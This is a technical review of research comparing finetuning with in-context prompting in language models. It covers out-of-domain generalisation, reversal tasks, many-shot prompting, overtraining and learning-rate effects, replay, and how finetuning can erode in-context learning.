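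### The same model and the same sixteen examples

Mosbach and colleagues compared finetuning and prompting on the same models, seven sizes of OPT, Meta's family of causal decoders, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They gave both methods the same 16 examples. Both methods restricted the model's answer to "Yes" or "No", so the scoring was also the same. They repeated each run with ten different sets of examples.

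They were mainly interested in whether the models would generalise out of domain, to data unlike the examples. They taught models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using examples from RTE or MNLI, and then tested them on HANS, which was built to catch models that rely on word overlap. Its sentence pairs share most of their words, as "The lawyer thanked the baker" and "The baker thanked the lawyer" do, so such models get many of them wrong.

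Small finetuned models did badly on HANS, which fits the older claim that finetuning teaches shortcuts, but larger ones did not. At 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, finetuned models scored 8 to 12 points higher on HANS than prompted models of the same size. At 30 billion, they were 2 points behind prompted models after finetuning on RTE and level with them after finetuning on MNLI.

Mosbach and colleagues nevertheless conclude that finetuning works better than prompting at 30 billion parameters, both in and out of domain. Out of domain, that conclusion seems to depend on how they chose which version of the weights to test. The figures above come from versions chosen by their in-domain score. Finetuned models looked better when the researchers chose versions by their HANS score. They found that 50 HANS examples are enough to pick a good version, but that is more than three times the 16 labelled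 examples the prompted model got.

The results also varied a lot between runs. Only 4 of the 10 prompted runs with the largest model generalised well from MNLI to HANS. On a third task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, only 10 of 70 finetuned models beat a constant guess. The results still show that finetuning does not inherently generalise poorly. With Pythia, another family of models, finetuning also matched or beat prompting at every size from 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

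### New facts and reversed questions

In the tasks so far, the model has to give the same kind of answer that the examples show. A developer may instead want the model to learn facts and use them in ways that don't appear in the training data. Finetuning has a known weakness here, called the reversal curse. After training on a sentence of the form "B's mother is A", a model often can't say who A's son is.

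Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested whether prompting avoids the problem. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same documents either as finetuning data or in the prompt. They used fictional people and made-up words so that the model would not already know the answers from pretraining.

| Dataset | What the model is given | What the test asks |
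|---|---|---|
| Fictional celebrities | 3,600 one-sentence descriptions | The name that fits a description, for people whose names always came first in the data |
| Simple reversals | 100 comparisons, each repeated ten times with varied openings | The correct reversal or its contradiction |
| Simple syllogisms | 69 pairs of linked statements | Which of six conclusions follows |
| Semantic structure | 2,200 short articles about 110 categories with made-up names | Rephrased facts, reversals, syllogisms, and facts about categories for which the data gives only the parent |

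One of the comparisons is "femp are more dangerous than glon." The test presents two options, "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp", and counts the one with the higher likelihood as the model's answer. Finetuning on the comparison raises the probability of "more dangerous than glon" after "femp are". It doesn't train the model to predict anything after "glon are", so the loss doesn't directly favour "less" over "more" there. When the comparison is in the prompt, the model can use it when scoring the options. It only needs to have learned in pretraining that "A is more X than B" goes with "B is less X than A".

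On the celebrity data, the prompted model was nearly perfect, while the finetuned one scored close to zero. This was much worse than guessing among four names, because the finetuned model always picked names that had followed a description in training. Prompting also did much better on the syllogisms, somewhat better on the simple reversals, and moderately better on the semantic structure. Finetuning had at least as much data as prompting. On the largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt, since longer contexts made the model do worse.

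Prompting did not always have a clear lead over finetuning. Its lead was minimal for categories about which the model knew only the parent. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, prompting did worse than finetuning on some tests, including the syllogisms. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words sharply lowered the prompted score, so the words themselves may explain part of the weaker result on "femp" and "glon". Finetuned models also got some reversals right in the semantic structure, possibly because other facts pointed to the answer. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" can also use the wings as a clue that "eagles are a type of bird".

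A preliminary experiment with procedures instead of facts fits the same pattern. The model had to learn invented rules for transforming formulas, such as turning 5^x into x^5. Prompting scored higher with few examples, but its score hardly changed as the number of examples grew, while finetuning kept improving.

Lampinen and colleagues propose prompting a model to write better finetuning data. With one prompt, they ask the model to rephrase and reverse each sentence in isolation. With another, they put the whole training set in the context and ask for every consequence of one document. For the sentence above, the model would write "glon are less dangerous than femp", and the developer would add that to the training set. Finetuning on the enlarged data nearly matched prompting on the celebrities and often beat it on the semantic structure.

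Augmenting the training data for reversals amounts to writing the test answers into it, because the augmentation prompt gives reversed sentences as examples. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) therefore leaves augmentation out of its celebrity test. In its other experiments, augmentation did not help at all with knowledge structures that were absent from the training data, so it works mainly for kinds of inference the developer anticipated. Letting the finetuned model reason before answering helped more than augmentation, but prompting remained the best method on strict reversals.

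How the developer arranges the documents also matters. Lampinen and colleagues got better results from augmented data when they split each document into single sentences. They suspect that a sentence teaches less when the text before it already reveals its content. *New News* (2025) reports an extreme case, where putting the news itself in front of the training text almost completely stopped models from learning it. The best finetuning method in that study was to have the model write questions and answers about the news and train on those.

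The results for rules are similar to those for facts. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) first trained models on instructions, such as short programs, together with examples of their execution, and then on new instructions alone. For Qwen3-14B, one instruction in the training data was as effective as up to 100 worked examples, but the model still followed it less reliably than an instruction in the prompt.

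### Learning a grammar

In natural-language tests, the test data may have been included in pretraining, and nobody can say exactly how far a new dataset is from the old one. These problems are hard to fix, but Ghosh and colleagues avoided both by having models learn invented grammars.

A grammar produces strings by applying rules at random. In one such grammar, one kind of phrase contains one piece from each of three groups: "3 1" or "1 2 3", "6 5" or "6 4 5", and "9 8 7" or "8 7". So "6 5 3 1 8 7" is a valid phrase. A phrase with one token missing, such as "6 5 3 8 7", which lacks the 1, is a near miss. The model sees between 1 and 1,024 valid strings, either in training or in its prompt, with no instructions.

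The test measures whether the model assigns a lower loss to new valid strings than to near misses. The score, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen valid string has a lower loss than a randomly chosen near miss, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because each comparison is within one model and one type of prompt, the scores for the two methods are comparable even if the raw losses are not. A falling loss on valid strings can be misleading by itself, because with few examples the loss on near misses falls too.

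Ghosh and colleagues tested 18 base models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, using the best number of training passes for finetuning and the best number of repetitions of the examples for prompting. With enough strings, such as 512, every finetuned model reached an AUC above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the average AUC for each model family ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Finetuning did better than prompting in most models, and its lead grew with more strings, although prompting came close in Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B.

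To test generalisation out of distribution, they changed one to five rules of the grammar after the model had learned it. Finetuning and prompting did about equally well. Both worked on the grammar that differed by one rule, and neither did well on more distant ones. This result may not extend to natural language, because when Ghosh and colleagues repeated the comparison on MNLI, finetuning generalised better, as Mosbach and colleagues had found.

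They also conclude that a larger model helps prompting but not finetuning. The evidence for this is mixed. The largest model did best with prompting in only some families, and Mistral 7B outperformed the 12-billion-parameter Mistral. Every model scored close to perfect after finetuning, so a larger one could not have done much better.

Replacing the digits with tokens that models had rarely seen in pretraining hurt prompting far more than it hurt finetuning. Lampinen and colleagues saw a similar drop with nonsense names. The study didn't tune the learning rate or batch size, so it may understate how well finetuning works.

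### Hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt

Prompts could once hold little more than sixteen examples. With long context windows, a prompt can now hold an entire training set, which researchers call many-shot prompting. Agarwal and colleagues found in 2024 that accuracy often keeps rising with more examples, particularly on structured tasks.

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, compared many-shot prompting with finetuning on five classification datasets with 6 to 151 labels. Going from 10 to 1,000 examples in the prompt raised the accuracy of a long-context Llama 2 7B by 36.8 points on average. They also finetuned Llama 2 7B, either by updating all the weights or by using LoRA, which trains small matrices that it adds to the frozen weights.

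With relatively few examples, prompting generally beat LoRA. On most datasets LoRA didn't match prompting even when trained on more examples than fit in a prompt, but full finetuning on far more examples performed best overall. On the dataset with 151 labels, neither kind of finetuning beat prompting with the same number of examples. Bertsch and colleagues think a classifier with many labels needs more training data. The comparison isn't quite equal, since the finetuned models used a classification head and the prompted ones scored the label text.

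Much of the benefit of a long prompt seems to come from the model finding a few relevant examples in it. When Bertsch and colleagues let each example attend only to nearby ones, and only the test question attend to all of them, performance was nearly the same. Consistent with this, choosing the examples most similar to each question, instead of random ones, improved performance on Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions, by 51.5 points when the prompt had one example. With 1,500 examples the improvement was only 4.9 points, probably because a random prompt that long already contains similar examples.

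The order of examples still matters in long prompts. Shuffling 1,000 examples in a prompt changed less than half as many predictions as shuffling 10, but sorting 1,169 examples by label cut accuracy by 25.7 points.

Stronger models gain less from thousands of examples. Bertsch and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B improved beyond the usual few-shot range but levelled off quite early, and some of the improvement came from giving fewer invalid labels. Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, found that Llama 3.1 8B levelled off on Banking77 at 50 to 70 examples for each of the 77 labels, or at least 3,850 in total. At about 27 tokens each, these add over 100,000 tokens to every question. Their best result came from only 77 examples, chosen for similarity to the question. The larger Llama 3.3 70B did better with fewer examples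 but got worse with the largest prompts.

Whether extra examples help also depends on the task. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, found that performance improved with more examples in classification and summarisation but showed no clear trend in translation or reasoning. When a task required using all the examples together instead of finding the closest one, the performance of many of the 12 models they tested dropped sharply at only 16,000 tokens.

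Tests on models from 2025 show the same levelling off. *MatheMagic* (2025) tests whether models can infer a hidden rule that changes the answers to mathematics problems, from up to 512 examples. GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano improved steadily up to about 32 examples and then stopped, while the two smallest Qwen2.5 models learned nothing. Qwen2.5 72B scored 51.3% with 512 examples but 81.7% when the prompt simply stated the rule. An instruction can therefore help more than hundreds of examples, if the developer can write the rule down.

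General models make poor use of examples when predicting a label from a row of values in a table. In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), GPT-5 mini scored 60.0% with 16 labelled rows, while a random forest, a standard statistical method, scored 63.5%. The study also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on many synthetic tables, and this model outperformed GPT-5 mini by about 12% with 128 to 1,024 rows in the prompt. Training can thus add some of the ability to use long prompts.

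Very small models may not be able to handle long prompts. In *AdapShot* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model scored lower with 128 examples than with none on all four tasks tested, falling from 0.687 to 0.182 on one of them.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the test questions require. Finetuning tends to do better when there are enough training examples and the questions resemble them. Prompting does better when the answer requires an inference that the training data never states, because the model can apply what it learned in pretraining to the text in the prompt. The two perform more similarly on shifted versions of the same task.

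In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) show most clearly how the number of examples matters. They tested Gemma 2 models on 23 BIG-Bench Hard tasks with 30 labelled examples and with all available examples, usually 150. The combined method in the last row finetunes on prompts that contain examples. Scores are average accuracy in percent.

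| Method | 2B, 30 examples | 9B, 30 | 27B, 30 | 2B, 150 | 9B, 150 | 27B, 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.2 | 57.1 | 64.6 | 37.6 | 56.6 | 64.2 |
| Finetuning | 27.3 | 52.8 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 69.7 | 72.6 |
| Both | 55.3 | 68.7 | 72.3 | 67.5 | 78.7 | 81.8 |

At every model size, prompting scores higher with 30 examples and finetuning scores higher with 150. Prompting gained nothing from the additional examples, even though its score in the table is the best over several prompt lengths. But most of the prompts contained no instructions, so prompting might do better if the developer also described the task.

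The point at which finetuning overtakes prompting varies greatly by task. In one task, the model must track whether the count of ones in a 20-digit string is even or odd. Gemma 2 27B got under 2% of the strings right with 300 examples in the prompt, while finetuning on about 100 examples brought it to 100%. In translation from English into Kurdish, however, more sentence pairs barely helped either method, and in the other direction finetuning made the model slightly worse.

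The choice of finetuning method and settings can determine whether finetuning beats prompting. Bornschein and colleagues chose the learning rate and number of passes separately for each task. They had the model predict each new example before training on it, and used the running score to choose settings without setting aside labels for validation. With 150 examples, finetuning the 9-billion-parameter model this way scored 69.7, 13 points above prompting. Using the same settings for all tasks scored only 60.2, which would have cut the lead to under 4 points. With 30 examples, full finetuning scored 52.8, below prompting at 57.1, while LoRA scored 59.1.

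A theoretical account, *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026), relates these results to how much information each method can hold. It gives conditions under which one method is certain to win:

- prompting wins if its gain is greater than min(I(Q; D), C) + K
- finetuning wins if its gain is greater than I(Q; D_w) + K

I(Q; D) is the information that the whole dataset D carries about the question Q, and I(Q; D_w) is the information carried by the part that fits in the context window. C is the most information that the trained weights can store, and K is what the model could gain just from correcting its starting predictions.

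If all the data fits in the window, no method can gain more than I(Q; D) + K, and all of that is available through prompting. Finetuning can then do better only to the extent that the model uses its prompt poorly. This seems to have happened in the grammar experiments, where finetuning did better in most models although both methods had the same strings. If the data does not fit in the window, finetuning can also gain information from the data left out of the prompt.

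Storage limits, by contrast, favour prompting, because a small enough set of trained parameters will never match prompting, however much data it trains on. This limit is unlikely to matter for a few dozen examples. The vectors that T-Few trains take up 4.2 megabytes, or about 34 million bits, while its 41 examples take up about 130,000 bits.

### Examples in both places

Combining finetuning with examples in the prompt beat either method alone in every column of the Bornschein table. Each training step puts a few earlier examples in front of a new one and trains the model on all the answers. At test time the prompt again includes examples. With 30 labels, a 9-billion-parameter model adapted this way outscored a prompted model three times its size. Most of the benefit came from the first example in the prompt, and going beyond about five added nothing. The combination was also less sensitive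 to the choice of settings, losing at most 2.7 points when Bornschein and colleagues used one setting for all tasks. However, the developer has to pay for both a training run and a longer prompt.

This seems to conflict with the finding in *New News* that putting context before the training text stops learning. The difference may be that the context in *New News* contained the fact to be learned, whereas other labelled examples show how to do the task without revealing the answer to the new example.

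When a model is finetuned with examples in its prompts, the choice of those examples affects how it uses examples at test time. *Contrast Matters* (2026) compares the usual ways of choosing them on translation, on turning questions into database queries, and on converting sentences in several languages into formal representations. Models finetuned with random examples gained little from examples at test time, even closely related ones. Models finetuned with similar examples were more likely to copy answers from the prompt and less accurate on inputs that had no close match in the data. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples, both within each prompt and across training batches, fixed both problems.

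## Whether gains in one regime carry over to another

Developers usually assume that a model pretrained for longer will also be better after finetuning. Those who put examples in a finetuned model's prompts assume that it can still use them. Researchers have found exceptions to both assumptions, mostly in small models, and disagree about the causes.

### When longer pretraining gives a worse finetuned model

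In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instruction-tuned a series of published intermediate checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model, on the same conversations. They then tested the tuned models on following instructions and on standard question-answering and reasoning benchmarks.

The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, but its instruction-tuned versions did not. After instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on following instructions and over 2% lower on several standard benchmarks than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint. Overall, it was about as good as the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint, so the second half of pretraining did not improve the instruction-tuned model. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, although the drops were small.

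After training to answer questions about images, the same checkpoints scored higher on the image task the longer they had been pretrained. They also got worse at text benchmarks, and on one benchmark the loss was large enough to cancel the benefit of longer pretraining. A longer-pretrained model may therefore learn the new task better while forgetting more of what it knew.

OLMo-7B showed no drop up to 3 trillion tokens, possibly because it had seen far less text for its size, about 430 tokens per parameter against 3,000 for OLMo-1B. OLMo-1B began to decline at around 2.5 trillion tokens. If the ratio of tokens to parameters determines when the decline starts, a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 17.5 trillion tokens to reach that point. Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion, would be close. Springer and colleagues leave open whether larger models would eventually decline too.

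### Growing sensitivity to changes in the weights

To find out why the drop occurs, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of C4. They then added Gaussian noise to the weights and measured how much perplexity on C4 rose. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models pretrained on more tokens.

Two opposing trends therefore determine the perplexity after the change. Suppose, for illustration, that a base model's perplexity is 30, 25, 22 and 21 at four successive lengths of pretraining, and the noise adds 1, 2, 4 and 8. The totals are 31, 27, 26 and 29. They fall at first because the base model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, then rise when the sensitivity grows faster. The curve is U-shaped, and it turns upward earlier with more noise. Finetuning at a fixed learning rate, which sets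 how far each training step moves the weights, produced the same shape.

Springer and colleagues also derive this pattern for a simple network made of two multiplied matrices. Such a network learns the features of its data one at a time, from the strongest (σ₁) to the weakest. If every weight then receives noise with variance γ², learning the nth feature changes the expected loss by at least

(2dγ² − σ_n) × σ_n

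where d is the number of input dimensions. Knowing the feature lowers the loss by σ_n², but noise now also disturbs that feature, which adds 2dγ²σ_n. With d = 10 and γ = 0.1, the break-even strength is 0.2. A feature of strength 0.5 can lower the loss by up to 0.15, while one of strength 0.1 raises it by at least 0.01. Extra pretraining eventually reaches features too weak to survive the noise.

In practice, developers try several learning rates, and a lower one can offset the sensitivity that comes with very long pretraining. When Springer and colleagues chose the best rate for each 30-million-parameter model, such pretraining eventually hurt performance on the finetuned task in only two of six datasets, but it eventually worsened perplexity on ordinary text in four. Long pretraining is therefore less of a concern for users who need only the finetuned task than for those who also want the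 model's general abilities.

An independent test gives weaker support for harm than for diminishing returns. For *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models of 1 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each with a complete learning-rate schedule. They considered intermediate checkpoints a problem because developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, so a checkpoint from the middle of a run has missed part of this decrease. They then trained the models further on mathematical text and finetuned them on worked mathematics problems.

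They report that some scores on tasks outside mathematics fell when the 1-billion-parameter models had more than 160 billion tokens of pretraining, but the changes between 160 and 320 billion tokens are small. Accuracy by majority vote over 16 answers fell from 25.6 to 24.8, while single-answer accuracy rose from 23.8 to 25.3. On mathematics, the majority-vote score rose from 14.2 to 16.1. Model size mattered much more. Going from 80 to 160 billion tokens doubled the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics score, from 13.2 to 26.4, while the smaller model's barely changed.

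### Learning-rate decay and sharpness

OLMo-1B's checkpoints all come from one run, so the later ones were trained on more tokens and had reached a lower learning rate. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue that the falling learning rate, and not just the number of tokens, causes catastrophic overtraining.

In a first experiment, researchers instruction-tuned four models of 1 billion parameters at several learning rates and compared them at the same training loss. Models tuned at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability. Since the training loss was the same, the learning rate affected which solution the models reached.

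The reason seems to be that longer steps change the model's internal representations more for the same reduction in loss. Rofin and colleagues measured how far each step turned these representations away from those of the base model. This drift grew in proportion to the length of the step, but the reduction in loss grew more slowly. In an invented example, if a step twice as long caused twice the drift but reduced the loss only 1.6 times as much, a model trained with the longer steps would drift 25% further to reach the same loss.

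The argument about pretraining depends on sharpness, how strongly the loss curves around the current weights (formally, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives). In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there. Halving the learning rate doubles this limit, so lowering the rate at the end of pretraining lets a model settle into a sharper region, where the same finetuning step does more damage.

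To check when sharpness and forgetting increase, Rofin and colleagues studied SmolLM 3B and Apertus 8B, which had an unusual schedule in which the learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining and fell only at the end. Sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. In SmolLM, forgetting after finetuning increased suddenly at the same point.

This evidence is good but incomplete. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that it is correlational and that most of their models have 1 to 3 billion parameters. Computing true sharpness takes too much computation at that size, so they added noise to the weights and measured how much the predictions changed, which is almost the same test that Springer and colleagues used. Rofin and colleagues' contribution is to link this sensitivity to the learning rate. Learning rate decay also can't easily explain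 everything, because Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models, and those with longer pretraining were still more sensitive.

Rofin and colleagues recommend finetuning with the lowest learning rate that doesn't hurt performance on the task. They also suggest keeping the learning rate higher during pretraining or shortening its decay. But Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, point out that the loss falls much faster during the decay than in the rest of pretraining. Skipping the decay therefore produces a worse base model, though it may be easier to finetune.

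Kotha and Liang's solution is to publish the model as it was before the learning-rate decay. In their experiments, models went straight from pretraining to the target data under one schedule, with the decay at the very end. Ordinary finetuning of a finished model would have needed 2.8 times as much target data to reach the same loss for instruction following, 6.4 times as much for mathematics and 9.9 times as much for code.

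### Replaying pretraining data and smoothing the loss

Developers who can't change the pretraining can still make the switch to finetuning less abrupt with replay, which means mixing text like the pretraining data into the finetuning data. Developers usually use replay to protect old abilities, but Kotha and Liang found that it can also improve the ability being finetuned.

One study trained models of 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, of which at most 4 million came from the target domain, and kept the number of training steps fixed. Replaying C4 in the best proportion had the same effect as having 1.87 times as much target data for instruction following, 1.49 times as much for mathematics and 1.09 times as much for code. Code probably gained least because C4 excludes it, so replaying C4 pulls the model further from the target.

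The benefit also appeared in larger models. Replay raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on web-navigation tasks by up to 4.5% and on a Basque reasoning test by about 2%. Llama's pretraining data isn't public, so Kotha and Liang used public data that resembles it. Replay takes extra compute. If replayed data makes up a share ρ of the training data, finetuning takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps, so it takes twice as long when half the data is replayed.

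The right amount of web text to mix into further pretraining is hard to predict. Qi and colleagues gave a 1-billion-parameter model 50 billion tokens of further pretraining on mathematics, with different amounts of web text mixed in, and then finetuned it on mathematics problems.

| Web text in the 50 billion tokens | Accuracy on word problems |
|---|---|
| None | 19.27% |
| 1.6 billion | 16.21% |
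| 8 billion | 21.01% |
| 16 billion | 15.22% |

They recommend a modest amount of replay based on the third row. But a little replay did worse than none for no obvious reason, so part of the pattern could be noise.

Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, fade the old objective out instead of keeping a constant share of it. At finetuning step k, the model trains on

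loss = (1 − α) × pretraining loss + α × finetuning loss, with α = min(k/τ, 1)

If τ is 1,000 steps, the pretraining loss has three quarters of the weight at step 250 and none from step 1,000 onwards. The idea is that the first few updates do the most damage, because they come before there is any information about which of the model's features the new task needs.

Patil and colleagues repeated the OLMo-1B experiment on two instruction datasets, using smoothing, constant replay and ordinary finetuning. Ordinary finetuning again gave worse results with longer pretraining. With smoothing, performance held steady or improved, and on one dataset the best result came from the last checkpoint, supposedly the most overtrained. Constant replay also helped. These results are the strongest evidence that overtraining is a problem with how people finetune long-pretrained models, and that the extra pretraining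 isn't wasted.

Both methods need the pretraining data or a substitute for it. Smoothing also requires choosing τ, and in the team's image experiments, keeping the old loss for too long stopped the model from learning the new task properly.

### Loss frontiers and early exposure

Customers often take a model that a company has instruction-tuned and finetune it on other data, which can damage what the model gained from instruction tuning. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal et al., 2026) studies whether the company can prevent this damage in advance.

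One study pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of C4. It then trained them on text about music or on instructions in stage two, and on another domain, such as chemistry, in stage three. It measured each final model's loss on the stage-three data and on the stage-two data. The stage-two loss shows how much of the earlier training survived.

A single pair of losses is not very informative, because the customer can trade one loss for the other by changing the learning rate. Feng and colleagues therefore ran stage three at many learning rates and plotted each method's Pareto frontier for the two losses. In an invented example, a low rate gives losses of 2.0 on music and 2.6 on chemistry, and a high rate gives 2.3 and 2.4. The customer can choose either pair, but only a change to earlier training would make 2.0 and 2.4 possible together.

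Early exposure, which mixes some of the stage-two data into pretraining, moved the frontier in all four combinations of data tested. It lowered the loss on the stage-two data, the chemistry or other new data, and ordinary web text. Results were similar for models with 1 billion parameters.

Including finetuning data in pretraining can have a benefit that appears only after a later round of finetuning. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues trained every model on music data until it stopped improving. The loss on music was then nearly the same whether the model had seen all of that data in pretraining or none of it. After further finetuning on chemistry, the models that had seen more of the music data in pretraining remembered it better. A developer who compared pretraining recipes immediately after instruction tuning would consider them equal.

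Early exposure might help because the model sees the same data more times. To rule this out, Feng and colleagues showed every model the music data exactly once and varied only how they split it between pretraining and stage two. Putting more of it in pretraining made the loss on music higher immediately after stage two but lower after the chemistry training. They conclude that it is best to put some of the data in each stage. If the model won't be finetuned again, the result favours keeping all the data for stage two.

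Replay and early exposure seem to partly overlap. When Kotha and Liang put three quarters of the target data into pretraining, replay during finetuning no longer helped and sometimes hurt. But Feng and colleagues tested whether a skill survived another round of finetuning and found that the two methods complemented each other.

### Models with the same loss that finetune differently

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) tests whether pretraining loss determines how well a model can be finetuned, in which case models with the same loss should finetune equally well. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small Transformers that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data.

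The models learned from statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, so a model had to work out the city's position from the statements. Finetuning then taught the models a new task, giving the angle between two lines that each join two cities. The four cities in each finetuning example were either all in the Americas or all outside them, while the test examples mixed the two groups.

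The final pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Pretraining loss explained only 17% of the variation in that accuracy. Two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised well, about as many as random selection would give. Accuracy on examples like the training data didn't predict which models generalised well either, since most models reached about 0.9 whether or not they generalised.

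Yang and Park attribute the difference to the internal map of the cities that each model happened to form. They trained two poor models further to match a good model's internal representations, then finetuned them, and accuracy rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Training a poor model to copy the good model's outputs left its accuracy at 0.07. In a separate version of the setup, models given the true coordinates reached 0.90, while models given shuffled coordinates stayed at 0.17.

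This task is artificial, and 216 of the 278 models never did better than the range that Yang and Park treat as failure. Language models that differ only in their random seed usually perform about equally well on standard tests. But transferring representations also worked in Pythia language models with 160 and 410 million parameters. In the smaller model, it raised accuracy on a hard form of two-step question from 0.256 to 0.403.

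### Whether finetuning costs a model its in-context learning

Instruction tuning on many tasks generally improves both zero-shot and few-shot performance, but finetuning on a single task can have the opposite effect. In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) finetuned Llama 2 7B on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of one of five tasks, two writing and three classification. They then tested it with and without examples in the prompt.

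On test data similar to the training data, the finetuned model with no examples in its prompt usually beat the base model with examples. Adding examples to the finetuned model's prompt helped little and often lowered its score, while the base model tended to improve with more examples.

A finetuned model that gains little from examples in the prompt hasn't necessarily lost an ability, because it may already know the task and have little to learn from them. Tests on less familiar data give better evidence. On text from other sources, finetuned models did worse than the base model at writing tasks, however many examples the prompt contained, but as well or better at classification tasks. Finetuning on classification usually ruined a model's performance on writing tasks, while finetuning on writing generally didn't harm classification.

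Yang and colleagues cite an explanation from Yihan Wang and colleagues, who called the problem format specialisation. A model finetuned on thousands of prompts that all end in one of two labels may learn to answer every prompt with a label. Wang's team proposed finetuning in two stages. They first freeze the model and train a short set of prompt vectors for the task, which capture the format. Then they finetune the weights with those vectors attached, and remove the vectors when using the model for other tasks.

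Yang and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy: putting examples into the prompts during finetuning. They found that this made models finetuned on writing tasks generalise better. Similarly, Bornschein and colleagues got their best results by finetuning on prompts with examples.

Some of the damage may come from their learning rate of 0.002, which is at least 20 times the rates Patil and colleagues used for OLMo-1B. If high rates cause more forgetting, as Rofin and colleagues found, a lower rate might have preserved more of the model's abilities.

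Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, show mathematically how finetuning can destroy in-context learning. They study a single simplified attention layer that solves regression problems. Each task is a list of d numbers, θ, and the correct answer to a question x is θ·x plus some noise. The prompt contains solved examples (x_i, y_i) and then the question, whose answer slot is set to zero. Apart from a term that stays at zero, the layer's prediction is the average, over the examples and the question itself, of

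(v·x_i + c·y_i) × (q + x_iᵀQx)

The numbers in v and c belong to the value matrix, which determines what information each example passes on. Those in q and Q belong to the query and key matrices, which determine how much weight each example gets.

After pretraining on many tasks, v and q are zero, c is about 1, and Q compares the question with each example. With many examples, the average approaches θ·x, the right answer. Without examples, the average contains only the question's own term, whose answer slot is zero, so the model always predicts zero.

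Finetuning on one task θ₀ without examples in the prompt requires the model's output, v·x × (q + xᵀQx), to equal θ₀·x for every x. This is possible only if xᵀQx is always zero, so finetuning has to remove the comparison between the question and the examples. If the prompt then contains many examples, their terms average out to zero and make the question's own term negligible, so the model goes back to predicting zero, even on the task it was finetuned for.

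The table gives the avoidable error as a share of the error from always predicting zero, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than that baseline. The few-shot columns assume unlimited examples, and the opposite task is −θ₀.

| What finetuning changes | Zero-shot, trained task | Few-shot, trained task | Few-shot, opposite task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All the attention weights | 0 | 1 | 1 |
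| Only the value matrix | 2/(d+4) | 1/(d+4)² | 1/(d+4)² |
| Only the value matrix, with an added few-shot loss | 2/(d+4) | 0 | 4/(d+4)² |

Changing only the value matrix leaves Q intact, so the model can still compare the question with the examples. With d = 16, the zero-shot error is 0.1 and the few-shot error is 0.0025, both close to the best possible. Adding a few-shot loss on the trained task removes the remaining few-shot error on that task but raises the few-shot error on the opposite task to 0.01, because the model now corrects for θ₀ when it processes the examples.

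Real language models have many layers and don't collapse this completely. Llama 2 7B's few-shot performance fell only somewhat after finetuning. Lee and colleagues report that experiments on real datasets agree with the direction of their results. The remedy is easy to apply, and Lee and colleagues cite an earlier LoRA experiment on writing database queries, in which adapting only the value matrix did about as well as adapting all the attention matrices.

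### Perplexity as a yardstick

How well a base model's loss predicts its later abilities became a policy question in November 2026, when Pachocki (2026) proposed for OpenAI, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, that developers compare their models by base-model perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. He mainly claims that post-training mostly harnesses an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text.

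According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), a summary of figures OpenAI published, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity, or average loss, of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token rose from 37% (e^−0.99) to 47% (e^−0.76). OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70.

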